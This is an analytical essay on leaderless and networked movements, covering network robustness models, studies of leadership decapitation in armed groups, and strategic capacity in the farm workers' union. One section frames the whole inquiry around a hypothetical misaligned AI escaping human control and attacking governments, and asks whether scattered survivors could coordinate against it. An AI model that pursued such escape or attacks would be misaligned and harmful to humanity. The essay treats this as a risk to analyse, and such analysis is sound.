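# Survivability and strategic capacity in leaderless and networked movements

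## Leaderless movements and the question they raise about humanity and AI

A leaderless movement is a political or social movement with no recognised person or body entitled to decide or speak for it. It may still have organisers, celebrities and informal leaders, but none of them can make commitments on behalf of the rest. Many of the large protest movements since 2010 have been leaderless. Most of those have also been networked, meaning that their members coordinate mainly through many direct links, often online, rather than through a chain of command.

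Survivability and strategic capacity both matter when a leaderless movement faces a hostile government. Survivability is the ability to keep functioning after losing members, leaders or links. Strategic capacity is the ability to choose a goal and suitable means, revise the plan as the opponent responds, and hold members to it. Leaderless movements seem to have considerable survivability but little strategic capacity, and the same feature may explain both.

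In early 2011, Egyptian authorities arrested Wael Ghonim, a Google executive who had secretly run the Facebook page that set off the protests against President Hosni Mubarak, but the protests continued. *Networked Politics from Tahrir to Taksim* (2013), by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, recounts Ghonim's story that Mubarak's top officials then tried to negotiate an end to the demonstrations with him. He could only chuckle, because he had no power to end them. The government could not stop the protests by buying off Ghonim, but he also could not have accepted a worthwhile offer on the protesters' behalf. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Freed Google executive behind Egypt revolt* described protesters' pride in having no single leader and, at times, a longing in Tahrir Square for someone to rally around.

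Tufekci found the same pattern in several countries. Movements without representatives were good at refusing something, such as a ruler or a building project, and poor at turning their numbers into law or policy. They also had trouble directing their own members. The Occupy camp in New York nearly closed because it could not restrain a few people who wanted to drum around the clock. (Tufekci later coined the term "tactical freeze" for a movement's inability to change course after its first rapid growth.)

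Most discussion of leaderless movements focuses on three episodes. One is Occupy Wall Street, which began in September 2011, when people camped in Zuccotti Park, in New York's financial district, to protest economic inequality and the political influence of the rich. Similar camps appeared in many other cities, and police cleared the New York camp that November.

The Arab uprisings began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread within months to Egypt, Libya, Syria and other countries. Mass protests drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, while Libya and Syria fell into civil war.

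In Hong Kong, huge protests began in June 2019 against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and the protesters' demands soon widened to include police conduct and democratic elections. The protests continued after the government withdrew the bill, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city.

### Centralised, decentralised and distributed structures

The usual vocabulary for these structures comes from telephone engineering. In the early 1960s Paul Baran was looking for a military communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. He was an engineer at RAND, a research organisation set up by the US Air Force. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared networks by how well they held together when an enemy destroyed their stations and links, and sorted them into three kinds.

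Suppose thirty neighbours are campaigning against a new road, and all of them need to know that Saturday's march has moved to Sunday. In a centralised structure, one organiser phones the other twenty-nine, and if the police arrest that organiser first, nobody hears. In a decentralised structure, three coordinators keep in touch and each phones nine people, so an arrest cuts off one group of nine. In a distributed structure, everyone phones a few others, so the news travels by many routes and no single arrest stops it. *The Beginnings of Packet Switching* (Baran, 2002) gives the long-distance telephone system of the American company AT&T as an example of a decentralised network. Most of its equipment would have survived an attack, but it depended on so few switching centres that the service would have failed anyway. Later writers on movements often say "decentralised" where Baran would have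 said "distributed".

This kind of robustness takes relatively few links. Baran found that a network became extremely robust once it had roughly three times the minimum number of links needed to join its stations. A station that survived the attack could then probably still reach nearly all the other survivors. Joining the thirty neighbours takes at least 29 links, so about 87 would make their network extremely robust, whereas linking every person to every other would take 435.

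But Baran was measuring whether messages could get through. Thirty neighbours in a dense mesh may all learn within an hour that the march is on Sunday and still have no way to decide whether it should be. Baran did not need to solve this problem, because his distributed network was meant to serve a centralized chain of command. He wanted a commander to be able to give orders from any point in the network, with traffic rerouted to match.

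"Networked" describes how a movement's members are linked, and "leaderless" means that it has no recognised authority. Neither term means "unorganised", as Kinuthia Ndung'u and Wanjira Wanjiru, two organisers of the 2024 protests that forced Kenya's government to withdraw a tax bill, argue in the Journal of Democracy's *What “Leaderless” Actually Means* (2026). Their movement debated strategy in live audio rooms on X, used WhatsApp and Telegram groups to change routes as the police moved, and paid bail and hospital bills from mobile-money accounts that trusted organisers ran and publicly accounted for. The uprising looked sudden but followed years of local organising. They write that the movement deliberately presented no leader, to deny the state its usual methods of co-optation (winning over leaders with offices, money or partial concessions), ethnic mobilisation and backroom deals. Ndung'u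 and Wanjiru are defending their own work, but a crowd without organisation could not have run the specific arrangements they list.

### The claim that such movements are hard to defeat

The anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine studied several American movements and concluded that the most common form was a "segmentary, polycentric, and integrated network", or SPIN, and that it suited social change better than central organisation did. Until the late 1960s, most observers and many activists had seen anything other than a centralised bureaucracy as disorganised or not yet fully developed. *The Structure of Social Movements* (Gerlach, 2001) restates the case for SPINs. A SPIN is segmentary because it consists of many groups that split, merge, grow and dissolve. It is polycentric because it has several leaders at once, often temporary and sometimes competing. It is integrated through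 overlapping membership, travelling speakers, joint events, shared reading and common enemies.

If local groups are autonomous and self-sufficient, some will probably survive the suppression of others, and new leaders, sometimes more radical ones, replace those the authorities remove. One group's exhaustion doesn't easily spread to the others either. When one group of protesters in the 1970s despaired of stopping a power line, another took up the fight. Even finding members can be difficult. In 2001, an FBI agent compared finding members of the Earth Liberation Front, a sabotage group, to grabbing Jell-O.

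Gerlach acknowledged that no person or group in such a movement can make decisions that bind even most of the participants, which makes a settlement "difficult, if not impossible". The leaders of one protest may agree to end it, but they cannot stop anyone from starting another. He thought such movements could still make gains when officials alarmed by a militant group strike a bargain with a moderate one. The militants then accuse the moderates of selling out, and the moderates come back asking for more. This can work well, but it requires an opponent who wants to bargain with somebody. Gerlach's examples come largely from the United States, where the authorities investigated and prosecuted activists but could also be influenced through lawsuits, lobbying and votes. Although the environmental movement as a whole had no leader, many of its segments were ordinary organisations with offices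 and officers, such as the Sierra Club, founded in 1892.

John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two analysts associated with RAND, extended the idea from protest to conflict in general. In 1992 they coined the word "netwar" for conflict short of conventional war in which dispersed groups organise as networks, often without a precise central command. In *The Advent Of Netwar* (1996), they thought it might become the dominant form of societal conflict in the twenty-first century. *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)*, the opening chapter of their 2001 collection *Networks and Netwars*, states the claim bluntly: "Hierarchies have a difficult time fighting networks." They argued that an attacker can usually find only portions of a network and may believe it beaten when it has survived the attack. Governments also divide work among agencies, and a network can operate in the gaps between them.

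Arquilla and Ronfeldt checked the claim against ten prominent conflicts between 1994 and 2000. They counted five substantial successes for the networked side, including the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle and the Serbian opposition's campaign of 2000, and three limited successes. They rated the campaign against military rule in Burma as undecided and perhaps failing, and the second Chechen war against Russia as a failure.

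This support is weaker than it appears from the totals. The cases were all front-page news, so networks that a government broke up early were unlikely to make the list. The cases also count different things as success. Drug cartels are among the substantial successes because they stayed out of the state's control, which shows survivability but is little evidence that a network can bring about a change it has chosen. Arquilla and Ronfeldt noted that the two worst results came against authoritarian governments willing to use substantial force. They warned readers not to "tout" netwar as an earlier writer had touted guerrilla war, since guerrillas have often lost.

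They added that a network's effectiveness over time may depend on principles and goals that its members hold deeply and have worked out through consultation, so that people far apart act alike without orders. This shared doctrine then partly replaces a commander, and works best for the kinds of events it was developed to handle.

The version most people know comes from a business book, *The Starfish and the Spider* (2006), by Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom. *Changing the Rules*, their own summary of the book, explains the title. A spider dies if you cut off its head, but a starfish has no head, and in a few species a severed arm can grow a whole new body. Their starfish organisations include Alcoholics Anonymous, Wikipedia, al Qaeda and a series of file-sharing services, each less centralised than the last, that replaced one another as record companies sued them out of existence. The book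 also found readers outside business. Ely (2010), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that organisers of the Tea Party, a conservative American protest movement, had taken it up.

The spider metaphor understates how well a movement with a leader can survive losing one. Organisations can replace their leaders, and the better ones prepare to. Sirianne Dahlum, Sooyeon Kang and colleagues, in an article republished by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), observe that Martin Luther King and Gandhi both had a "deep bench" of potential successors.

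### The Apache example

Brafman and Beckstrom's main historical evidence is the Apache of what is now the American Southwest and northern Mexico. In their account, Spain brought down the Aztec empire within two years by killing its ruler and besieging its capital, but failed against the Apache, who had no ruler or capital. Apache followed a *nant'an*, who led by example and could not command anyone. When the Spanish killed one nant'an, another took his place, and when they raided villages, the Apache became nomads. The Apache held off the Spanish, then the Mexicans, then the Americans for two hundred years. By this account, they lost only when American officials gave the nant'ans cattle to distribute. Control of a scarce resource gave the nant'ans real power in place of moral standing, and Apache society became centralised enough for the government to control.

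The Apaches' long resistance to the Spanish is well attested, but saying that the Spanish lost is too simple. Matthew Babcock's *Apache Adaptation to Hispanic Rule* (2016) describes how, from 1786, drought and coordinated attacks by Spanish troops and their Indian allies led thousands of Apaches to settle in reservation-like communities near Spanish forts. At their height in the late 1790s, these communities stretched from Laredo to Tucson.

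The evidence for the cattle story is weaker. *The San Carlos Indian Cattle Industry* (Getty, 1963) draws on the anthropologist Harry Getty's study of one Arizona reservation's agency files and his interviews with its older residents. It gives the story some support, since chiefs whom the government had picked or recognised did for a time draw the beef ration and hand it out to their bands. But those bands were already living on a reservation under an agent's control, and officials removed one or two chiefs who proved too assertive, which suggests that the beef had given the chiefs little power of their own. One elderly man recalled each head of family receiving five live cattle in 1884, most of which the owners promptly slaughtered. Rations may help to explain how the government managed people it had already confined, but not how it overcame those still fighting.

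Force and hostages explain that better. According to the National Park Service's *The Apache Wars Part II*, the last free band of Chiricahua Apache numbered 37 in the summer of 1886, including 18 warriors. About 5,000 US Army personnel and 3,000 Mexican soldiers, along with nearly 1,000 volunteers, hunted them for five months without catching them. General Nelson Miles then decided to banish the 434 Chiricahua living at San Carlos, including the fugitives' close relatives, to prison in Florida. Two Apache scouts who knew members of the band told its war leader, Geronimo, and he agreed to surrender.

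Loose authority had also hurt the Apache earlier. In the 1870s two Chiricahua leaders, Taza and Juh, agreed with a US agent to move their people to San Carlos. Geronimo stirred up a quarrel between them, and two thirds of the Chiricahua left with Geronimo and Juh instead. The Americans were no more reliable. Getty remarks that abolishing the Chiricahua reservation broke faith with the people on it. Even so, a government facing the Apache could make terms with some bands while it pursued others, and could recruit Apache scouts, without having to find and remove a central leader.

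### Why the question arises for AI

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers fear that a very capable one could escape human control and then attack the people and institutions able to stop it. One reply resembles the argument about starfish. More than eight billion people live on Earth, in every climate and some two hundred states. An attack that destroyed capitals, armies and communications might well leave many of them alive. RAND researchers started from a similar thought when they examined whether AI could cause human extinction. On this view, humanity could fight on after losing its governments, as a starfish organization does after losing its leaders.

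Even if many people survived an AI attack, it is doubtful that humanity could fight on. Scattered groups can survive without making decisions together. To shut down machines on several continents, or to negotiate terms and keep them, they would have to agree on a plan, trust strangers to do their part, and change the plan when the machines responded. Protesters in Cairo and Hong Kong found this hard even with working telephones and a shared grievance. Survivors would have only their survival in common, and they might face an opponent that would not bargain and would readily use force, the kind against which netwar had its poorest results. Could people in that position agree on a course of action and keep to it without governments or recognised leaders?

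## Surviving the loss of leaders

Saying that a movement survived the loss of its leaders can mean any of four things. Its members may still be alive, free and willing to take part. They may still be connected, so that a message from one can reach most of the others. They may still be active, whether by marching, striking or shooting. Or they may still share a direction, so that their actions in different places serve the same aim and they can change course together.

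Suppose thirty neighbours are campaigning against a new road, and the police arrest their organiser. The other twenty-nine still live nearby and have one another's phone numbers. On Monday ten of them block the building site. On Tuesday five others offer a councillor a compromise route, and that night somebody slashes the tyres of a digger. The campaign is busier than before the arrest, but it no longer has an aim anyone could state, and the councillor has no reason to think a compromise would end the blockade.

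A disaster that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million alive, but they might have few links to one another and no common direction.

### How networks come apart

Baran measured survivability as the share of the original stations that escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of survivors, so an intact station cut off from that group counted as lost.

In a network of 10,000 people who each know four others on average, with the acquaintances scattered at random, about 98 per cent belong to a single connected group. If half of the people are removed at random, the 5,000 survivors have two contacts left on average, yet about 80 per cent of them, or 4,000 people, can still reach one another through some chain of acquaintances. Survivability by Baran's measure is 40 per cent, because it is calculated as the share of the original 10,000 who survive and remain connected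 to this group.

To derive the 80 per cent figure, let S be the share of survivors in the main connected group. A survivor falls outside that group only if none of their remaining contacts is in it. With two random contacts on average, the chance of this is e^(−2S), so S = 1 − e^(−2S), which gives S ≈ 0.80. Of the roughly 1,000 survivors outside the group, nearly 700 have no surviving contacts, and the rest are in small clusters.

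Further losses do disproportionate harm. If the network loses 70 per cent of its people, the survivors average 1.2 contacts each and only 31 per cent of them are in the main group. At 75 per cent, they average one contact each and no large group remains. A real community averaging four contacts each would probably fragment after fewer losses, because people's friends tend to know one another and so provide fewer separate routes through the network.

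In a star network of 10,000 people, which Baran called centralised, removing the person at the centre leaves the other 9,999 unable to reach one another. A star is less vulnerable to random losses. If half the people are lost at random, the centre has an even chance of surviving, and if it does, all the survivors remain connected.

In *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (2000), the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and an average of four links per node. In one, the links were random. The other was "scale-free": most nodes had few links and a few hubs had many, roughly as on the World Wide Web. Removing 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes at random barely changed the average number of steps between the remaining nodes, because almost all the nodes removed had few links. Removing the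 most connected 5 per cent doubled that number, and further removals soon broke the network into fragments.

A leaderless movement may still depend on very few people. Online movements usually have hubs, because newcomers tend to follow the accounts and join the channels that many people already follow. Suppose a movement of 10,000 gets most of its news from twenty members who run channels. If the police arrest 100 members at random, they have roughly an 82 per cent chance of missing all twenty. If they know who the twenty are, they can silence every channel with twenty arrests.

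These models leave out repair. Albert and colleagues removed nodes from a fixed network, whereas people who lose one channel can open another. Egypt's protests, for example, outlasted Ghonim's arrest. But repair takes time, and members must be able to tell a genuine replacement from one the police set up.

### Armed groups that lost their leaders

Most of the statistical evidence on survival comes from armed groups, because governments have killed or captured their leaders hundreds of times. Researchers use the term "decapitation" for removing an organisation's leaders to disable it. Because these groups had leaders, the studies show what happens to organisations that lose a leader, but provide much less evidence about whether they would have been safer if they had never had one.

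In a 2009 study, the political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases of decapitation, the removal of a group's leaders, from 1945 to 2004. She summarised the findings in *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, written for the Combating Terrorism Center after US forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Fifty-three per cent of the groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70 per cent of those that kept their leaders. Groups less than ten years old were the most likely to collapse after losing a leader, and groups more than forty years old never did. Decapitation rarely worked against groups with more than 500 members. Jordan concluded that it was ineffective overall and, against older and larger groups, worse than doing nothing.

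The gap between 53 and 70 per cent is a poor measure of decapitation's effect. A group has to last a while before a government can find its leader, so many short-lived groups are counted among those that never lost one. Governments also hunt hardest for the leaders of the groups that worry them most, and those groups may be more resilient already.

Two articles in the spring 2012 issue of *International Security* reached the opposite conclusion. Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and recorded 204 cases in which a government killed or captured a top leader. With a few exceptions, he included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks and killed someone. He counted a group as ended after two years without an attack, so his study measures whether attacks continued. He estimated how losing a leader changed a group's chance of ending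 in a given year, controlling for factors such as the group's size, ideology and allies, and the wealth of the state it was fighting.

Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that did not, depending on whether Price assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely. The effect was largest for young groups. In his model, losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending by e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is the group's age in years. This makes the risk nearly nine times as high for a new group and about four times as high for a ten-year-old one. At twenty years the formula still gives a factor of two, but Price thought there might be no effect by then, presumably because too few groups live that long for a reliable estimate.

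He argues that this is because terrorist groups are unusually bad at replacing leaders. They depend on charisma because they have no legal authority. Secrecy also discourages leaders from writing down how the organisation works, and fear of a coup discourages them from training a deputy. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, prepared nobody to take over. Drug cartels are violent and secretive too, but money keeps attracting successors, and the cocaine trade continued after a US and Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar in 1993.

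Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* dealt more directly with the problem that governments choose whom to hunt and when. He compared successful attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides the outcome. In 1916, for example, a team working for the US Army poisoned the morning coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it but became only mildly ill. In a sample of 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003, Johnston found 118 attempts, of which 46 succeeded. The successes and failures occurred under similar conditions on most of the measures he had, although the countries where attempts succeeded tended to have larger populations.

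Johnston found that wars were 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt to remove an insurgent leader succeeded than in a year when one failed, and governments were 32 points more likely to win. Because there were so few cases, the true figure for ending the war could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 43 points. Johnston also checked whether failed attempts made matters worse, which would have exaggerated the effect of success, and found little evidence that they did.

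Even so, most insurgencies seem to have outlived the year in which they lost a leader. About 9 per cent of campaigns ended in an ordinary year, and adding the 27 or 28 percentage points associated with losing a leader brings that to about 36 or 37 per cent.

In *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), Jordan returned to the question with far more data, covering 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016, and again found no general effect. Groups that lost leaders were no more likely to end than groups that kept them, and the most active organisations became more active afterwards.

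### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a leader. Price and Johnston included only the top leader or leaders. Jordan also counted senior figures below them, which helps explain why she had so many more cases. An organisation should find it easier to replace a regional commander than a founder. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objected that looking only at top leaders could bias the results towards success, and that the United States was by then aiming many of its strikes at people below the top.

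The researchers also studied different sets of groups. In Price's data, about 70 per cent of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, against 58 per cent of those that did not. The corresponding figures in Jordan's first study were 53 and 70 per cent. These raw comparisons point in opposite directions, so the choice of groups evidently matters a great deal. Price left out groups that had done little harm, many of which would probably have disappeared even if no one had targeted their leaders. Johnston studied insurgencies, whether or not they attacked civilians.

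Researchers also disagree about how long to wait before judging whether removing a leader worked. According to Price, Jordan's first study counted it as a success only if the group collapsed within two years, which he compared to giving up on chemotherapy because of its side effects. Jordan answered that if a group lasts another ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused its collapse. Both objections are reasonable.

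Studies also disagree about the effect of a campaign's age. Johnston found signs that losing a leader does more damage in older campaigns, while Price and Jordan found the opposite. But Johnston only compared campaigns above and below ten years old, and Jordan suspects that his result might change if he separated out the oldest ones.

Some of the underlying attack counts may be badly wrong. Tankel's *No Silver Bullets* introduces a set of reviews of Jordan's book, including one by Craig Whiteside, who studies the Islamic State. Jordan counts five attacks in 2006 by al-Qaeda in Iraq, the Islamic State's forerunner. Whiteside has collected 1,104 of the movement's statements from that year, and more than nine in ten of those from 2006 and 2007 claimed at least one attack. He still thinks Jordan's overall conclusion is probably right, but errors of this size make it hard to trust findings about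 whether attacks rose or fell.

Johnston's comparison gives the best evidence that losing the top leader itself harms a group, because he did not have to compare targeted groups with untargeted ones. It is also compatible with much of what Jordan found. Losing a leader can make collapse several times more likely, and most organisations may still survive, especially old ones that lose a deputy.

### Offices and supporters

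In Jordan's account, bureaucracy and popular support do most to help a group outlast its leaders. A bureaucratic group has departments, rules and a division of labour, so its work can continue while somebody new takes charge. Popular support brings recruits, money and places to hide. Religious and separatist groups often have more of this support, and they do not need one person to explain their beliefs. Jordan (2014), in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, applied the argument to al-Qaida and concluded that bin Laden's death was unlikely to cause a significant decline.

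Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, had both advantages. It provided schools and social services while also fighting Israel. In 2004, Israel killed two top Hamas leaders, Ahmad Yassin and Abdul Aziz al-Rantisi. According to the article for the Combating Terrorism Center, the killings disrupted Hamas for a time but increased its support, and in 2006 it won the Palestinian legislative elections.

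Price's results only partly fit this account. Religious groups were generally harder to destroy than nationalist ones, but almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader. He also found that size had no effect, though it should have one if large groups survive because they have more administration.

If Jordan is right, a durable organisation survives because it has posts that other people can fill, which makes it rather unlike the starfish that Brafman and Beckstrom admired. The Islamic State tied authority to the office of caliph, so in 2019 its branches stayed loyal to a successor whose real name it did not reveal. Megan Stewart, another of the reviewers Tankel introduces, argues that the features Jordan identifies are what make a group an insurgency in the first place. Many insurgencies hold territory and govern people, and are on their way to becoming states.

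Hamas and al-Qaida had a hierarchy at the top and largely independent local networks or branches below. Jordan, in her article for the Combating Terrorism Center, thinks this combination made them hard to weaken. Johnston doubts that decentralisation helps. He points out that small cells that cannot safely meet or talk will struggle to organise anything large.

Nobody in this debate had good data on how groups were structured. Price tried to include structure, but outsiders often cannot establish how a clandestine group works, so he recorded only whether each group had one leader or several. He called this measure weak, and it made no significant difference. A group with no leader cannot lose one, so it could not appear among the decapitated groups in any of these studies. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence for the popular belief that leaderless groups survive best.

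Price found that groups with allies were up to 52 per cent less likely to end than groups without them. This gives the network argument some support, although it concerns links between organisations rather than individuals. Allies can share money and information, and a government facing several groups has to divide its efforts.

People who survived an attack on humanity would presumably sympathise with one another's cause, but they would be much less likely to still have the offices, records and trained deputies that keep an organisation going, since those are easier to destroy than a scattered population.

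### Active but out of control

An organisation can also become more violent after losing a leader. Hamas's chief bomb maker, Yahya Ayyash, was assassinated in 1996, and Jordan notes that four bus bombings in response killed more than fifty people. Johnston is sceptical of such "martyrdom effects" in general, partly because the tip that leads a government to a militant leader often comes from the leader's own side. But as Jordan says, a revenge attack takes only a few people, and it can be strategic because it shows the enemy that the group can still operate.

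In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) looked for another explanation by studying American drone strikes in north-western Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Like Johnston, she compared hits with misses. Her data cover thirteen groups and 45 strikes aimed at their leaders, 15 of which killed the target. Hits and misses were similar in most respects, but hits became more common over time, and she allowed for this.

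In the second month after a strike hit its target, the group carried out 48 per cent more attacks worldwide than after a miss. The difference was 70 per cent in the third month and 53 per cent in the sixth, and in the other months it was too small to distinguish from chance. Strikes that missed had no detectable effect on attacks. Rigterink found that groups brought forward too few planned attacks to explain the increase.

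Rigterink thinks that fighters often want more violence than their leaders do, because leaders have learned that killing civilians reduces support for the group. A new leader may have less authority, or may avoid phones and meetings for fear of drone strikes, so the fighters do as they like. Consistent with this explanation, attacks on civilians rose, as did attacks that no group claimed, perhaps because leaders preferred to disown them. The increase was larger in groups that had relied more on central control. Fighting among militants also became more common, as did first attacks by small affiliated groups, which Rigterink used as a sign that the larger groups were splintering.

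The evidence is not conclusive. Claimed attacks and attacks on military targets also rose, which would make sense if the groups were trying to prove they were still strong. The main result also depends on counting attacks by al-Qaida's branches in Iraq, Yemen and elsewhere as attacks by al-Qaida. When Rigterink left most of the branches out, the increase disappeared. She argues that they belong in the count because al-Qaida's leaders in Pakistan at least tried to control them. But al-Qaida in Iraq ignored orders to stop beheading people, so a dispersed organisation could lack common direction even with its leaders alive.

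Johnston found fewer attacks after a successful strike in most of his estimates, which seems to contradict Rigterink, but he studied only top leaders. In her data, just two of the 15 leaders who died had ever been first in command. Losing a deputy may weaken an organisation's control over its fighters without crippling it.

Whether the Shining Path survived the loss of its leader also depends on what counts as survival. Johnston writes that Guzmán's capture in 1992 "crippled the group's bid for power". Jordan finds that the group's activity did not fall significantly until a later leader was arrested in 1999. Both may be right, if the group kept fighting for those seven years with little chance of taking power.

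### Factions in protest movements

There is less evidence of this kind on protest movements. Individual cases show that a cause can survive the jailing of its leaders. Hong Kong jailed leaders of its 2014 protests and faced far larger ones in 2019. In *Crackdowns and coalitions*, a doctoral thesis at American University, Chesterton (2023) looked for a more general pattern in how movements survive repression. Among "maximalist" movements, which seek to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede, those with high levels of factional conflict were more likely to survive than unified ones. The risk of suppression stayed constant throughout a movement's life.

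Chesterton also examined individual cases. She argues that decentralised leadership and networks were vital to the survival of Ukraine's Maidan protests of 2013–14. She draws a more qualified conclusion from two less radical movements that the FBI had secretly worked against: factions help a movement survive if they also cooperate.

Factional conflict could help a movement survive because a government that crushes or buys off one faction still has to deal with the others, much as Gerlach argued. It could also be partly a result of survival, since people in a movement that lasts only a month have little time to quarrel. In either case, the splintering that Rigterink treats as a loss of control resembles what Chesterton associates with survival. A movement with feuding factions may be very hard to eradicate but unable to agree on its goals.

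### Hezbollah, Hamas and Iran in 2024 and 2025

Israel has since killed leaders on a scale that few of the older cases match. In September 2024 it attacked the communication links of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, by detonating thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies that the group had issued to its members. Ten days after the first explosions it killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah since 1992, and it killed his likely successor the following week.

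After Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024, the group's fighters continued to fire rockets and resist Israeli troops in southern Lebanon. Its leadership also kept at least some control over them. Nasrallah had refused to stop fighting while the war in Gaza went on. Under his former deputy, Naim Qassem, Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire that November without an end to that war, and its fighters largely held their fire in the following months. Hezbollah was much weaker by then and had little choice, but it could still reverse a policy and get its members to comply.

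Hamas lost its political chief, Ismail Haniyeh, in July 2024 and his successor, Yahya Sinwar, in October. A committee of senior figures then took over. When its negotiators agreed to a ceasefire a year later, militants in Gaza released all twenty surviving Israeli hostages within days. The militants had spent two years hiding in tunnels and ruins, yet they gave up their most valuable bargaining chip because people outside Gaza had agreed to it.

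On the first day of the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the commander of its Revolutionary Guards and several other generals. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, quickly named replacements, and Iran fired missiles at Israel that night. Because Khamenei survived that war, it showed how fast a state can replace its officers but not what happens when it loses the person who appoints them.

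All three could replace lost leaders from their deputies, councils or ranks, as Jordan's account would predict. Hezbollah and Hamas could also still make an agreement and hold their fighters to it, which nobody in a leaderless movement would have been able to do.

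## Strategic capacity and what it consists of

An organisation that can hold its members to a decision may still make bad decisions. Marshall Ganz, an organiser who later taught at Harvard, wanted to know why some groups keep finding good plans while better-funded rivals do not. His *Why David Sometimes Wins* (2009) defines strategic capacity as the ability to devise good strategy, and strategy as turning the resources you have into the power you need. In 1955 the Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, had little money or influence, but they made up most of the city's bus passengers. By withholding their fares together, they turned the money each had spent on rides into power over the bus company, which depended on it.

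Ganz thinks strategic capacity comes from motivation, relevant knowledge and good learning habits, and he illustrates all three with the story of David and Goliath. David commits himself to the fight before he knows how to win it, and this makes him look for a way. Because he is skilled with a sling, he sees that the stones in a stream bed are weapons. He also tries on the king's armour, finds he cannot fight in it, and rethinks the problem.

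According to Ganz, a team usually develops strategy, and it does better if its members come from different backgrounds, know different people and have used different tactics. The team also needs regular, open discussions in which it has the authority to make decisions. Ganz prefers that teams negotiate and then vote, rather than follow orders or seek consensus, because a vote lets the group act while the losing side keeps its opinion, which the group may need later. An organisation funded by members' dues soon finds out when members dislike what it is doing, whereas one funded by grants can repeat a mistake for as long as its funding continues.

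This definition covers devising a plan but not getting people to follow it. A union can largely assume that people will follow its plan because it has members, officers and contracts, but a leaderless movement cannot assume this.

### The farm workers and their richer rivals

Attempts to build a lasting farm workers' union in California had failed repeatedly since 1900. In the early 1960s three organisations were trying again. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, ran the Agricultural Workers Organizing Committee (AWOC). The Teamsters, then the largest union in the country, already represented 50,000 of the state's cannery, packing and food-processing workers. Cesar Chavez led the newest organisation, a small association founded in 1962 with little money, which became the United Farm Workers (UFW).

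In 1965 Filipino grape workers persuaded AWOC to authorise a strike of 800 people for a wage of $1.40 an hour. It was much like earlier farm strikes. A week later Chavez's association brought 2,000 Mexican workers out on strike and began to turn the dispute into a civil rights campaign. The campaign drew support from churches and students and included a consumer boycott of Schenley Industries, a national liquor distributor that grew grapes locally. In March 1966 strikers began a 300-mile march to the state capital. A week before they were due to arrive, Schenley's lawyer telephoned Chavez to settle, because their arrival was likely to become a national rally against the company.

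Schenley employed only about 300 farm workers, but Ganz calls its union contract the first real one in the history of Californian farm labour. AWOC had not won a contract in seven years. The UFW soon absorbed AWOC, and by July 1970 an international boycott had brought the whole table grape industry under contract.

Ganz (2000), in *Resources and Resourcefulness* and again in the book, argues that the usual explanations cannot account for the UFW's success. If resources decided the outcome, AWOC or the Teamsters should have won. All three organisations had the same opportunity when the government stopped importing Mexican contract workers and the civil rights movement made the public more sympathetic. The UFW's religious and civil rights message did appeal to people, but that doesn't explain why its rivals failed to use it. Religion Dispatches' *Why David Sometimes Wins*, a review of the book,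 quotes a rival organiser who dismissed the strike as "a trade union dispute, not a civil rights movement or a religious crusade". Chavez's charisma doesn't explain the success either, since many groups have charismatic leaders and few of them succeed.

In Ganz's account, the UFW's leaders were more deeply committed than AWOC's and had much wider contacts among farm workers, clergy, students and other unions. AWOC's leaders were mostly older white men from industrial unions who spoke no Spanish, and senior officials controlled them tightly.

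Because Ganz compares choices that the three organisations made at the same moments between 1959 and 1967, he can largely set aside changes in the wider world. But their circumstances differed in at least one important way, because federal law barred AWOC and the Teamsters from using secondary boycotts and left the UFW free to use them. A secondary boycott puts pressure on a business that deals with the employer, such as a shop that sells its grapes. Wells and Villarejo point out this difference in *State Structures and Social Movement Strategies* (2004), and from 1969 growers lobbied hard to close this gap in the law. Ganz replies that the rivals could still have organised ordinary consumer boycotts, which is true, but theirs would have been weaker than the UFW's.

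Commitment and openness are also easy to find in the team that won. Ganz worked for the UFW for sixteen years and sat on its board for eight of them. He says he has built a framework for others to test and has not measured the effect of any single factor.

The UFW also had to recover from defeat. Growers resisted renewing its grape contracts in 1973, and the union lost most of them. It then combined strikes and boycotts with a push for a state law. California's new governor, Jerry Brown, drafted a bill close to what growers wanted, and the UFW mobilised against it until he accepted most of the union's terms. The resulting Act of 1975 gave Californian farm workers the right to vote for a union and required employers to bargain with it. Wells and Villarejo credit this largely to the union's pressure, though they aren't entirely independent, since they thank Ganz for his insights and for reading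 drafts.

### How the union lost its strategic capacity

The union's later history is a better test of the theory, because the leader stayed the same while his way of running the organisation changed. By 1977 the UFW had more than 100 contracts and over 50,000 dues-paying members. Chavez then came under the influence of Charles Dederich, the founder of Synanon, a drug treatment programme that had turned into a cult. He introduced a Synanon practice called "the game", in which ten to fifteen people attacked one another verbally for up to three hours. In the spring of 1978 he required 200 staff to attend every week, and some of them had to travel five hours.

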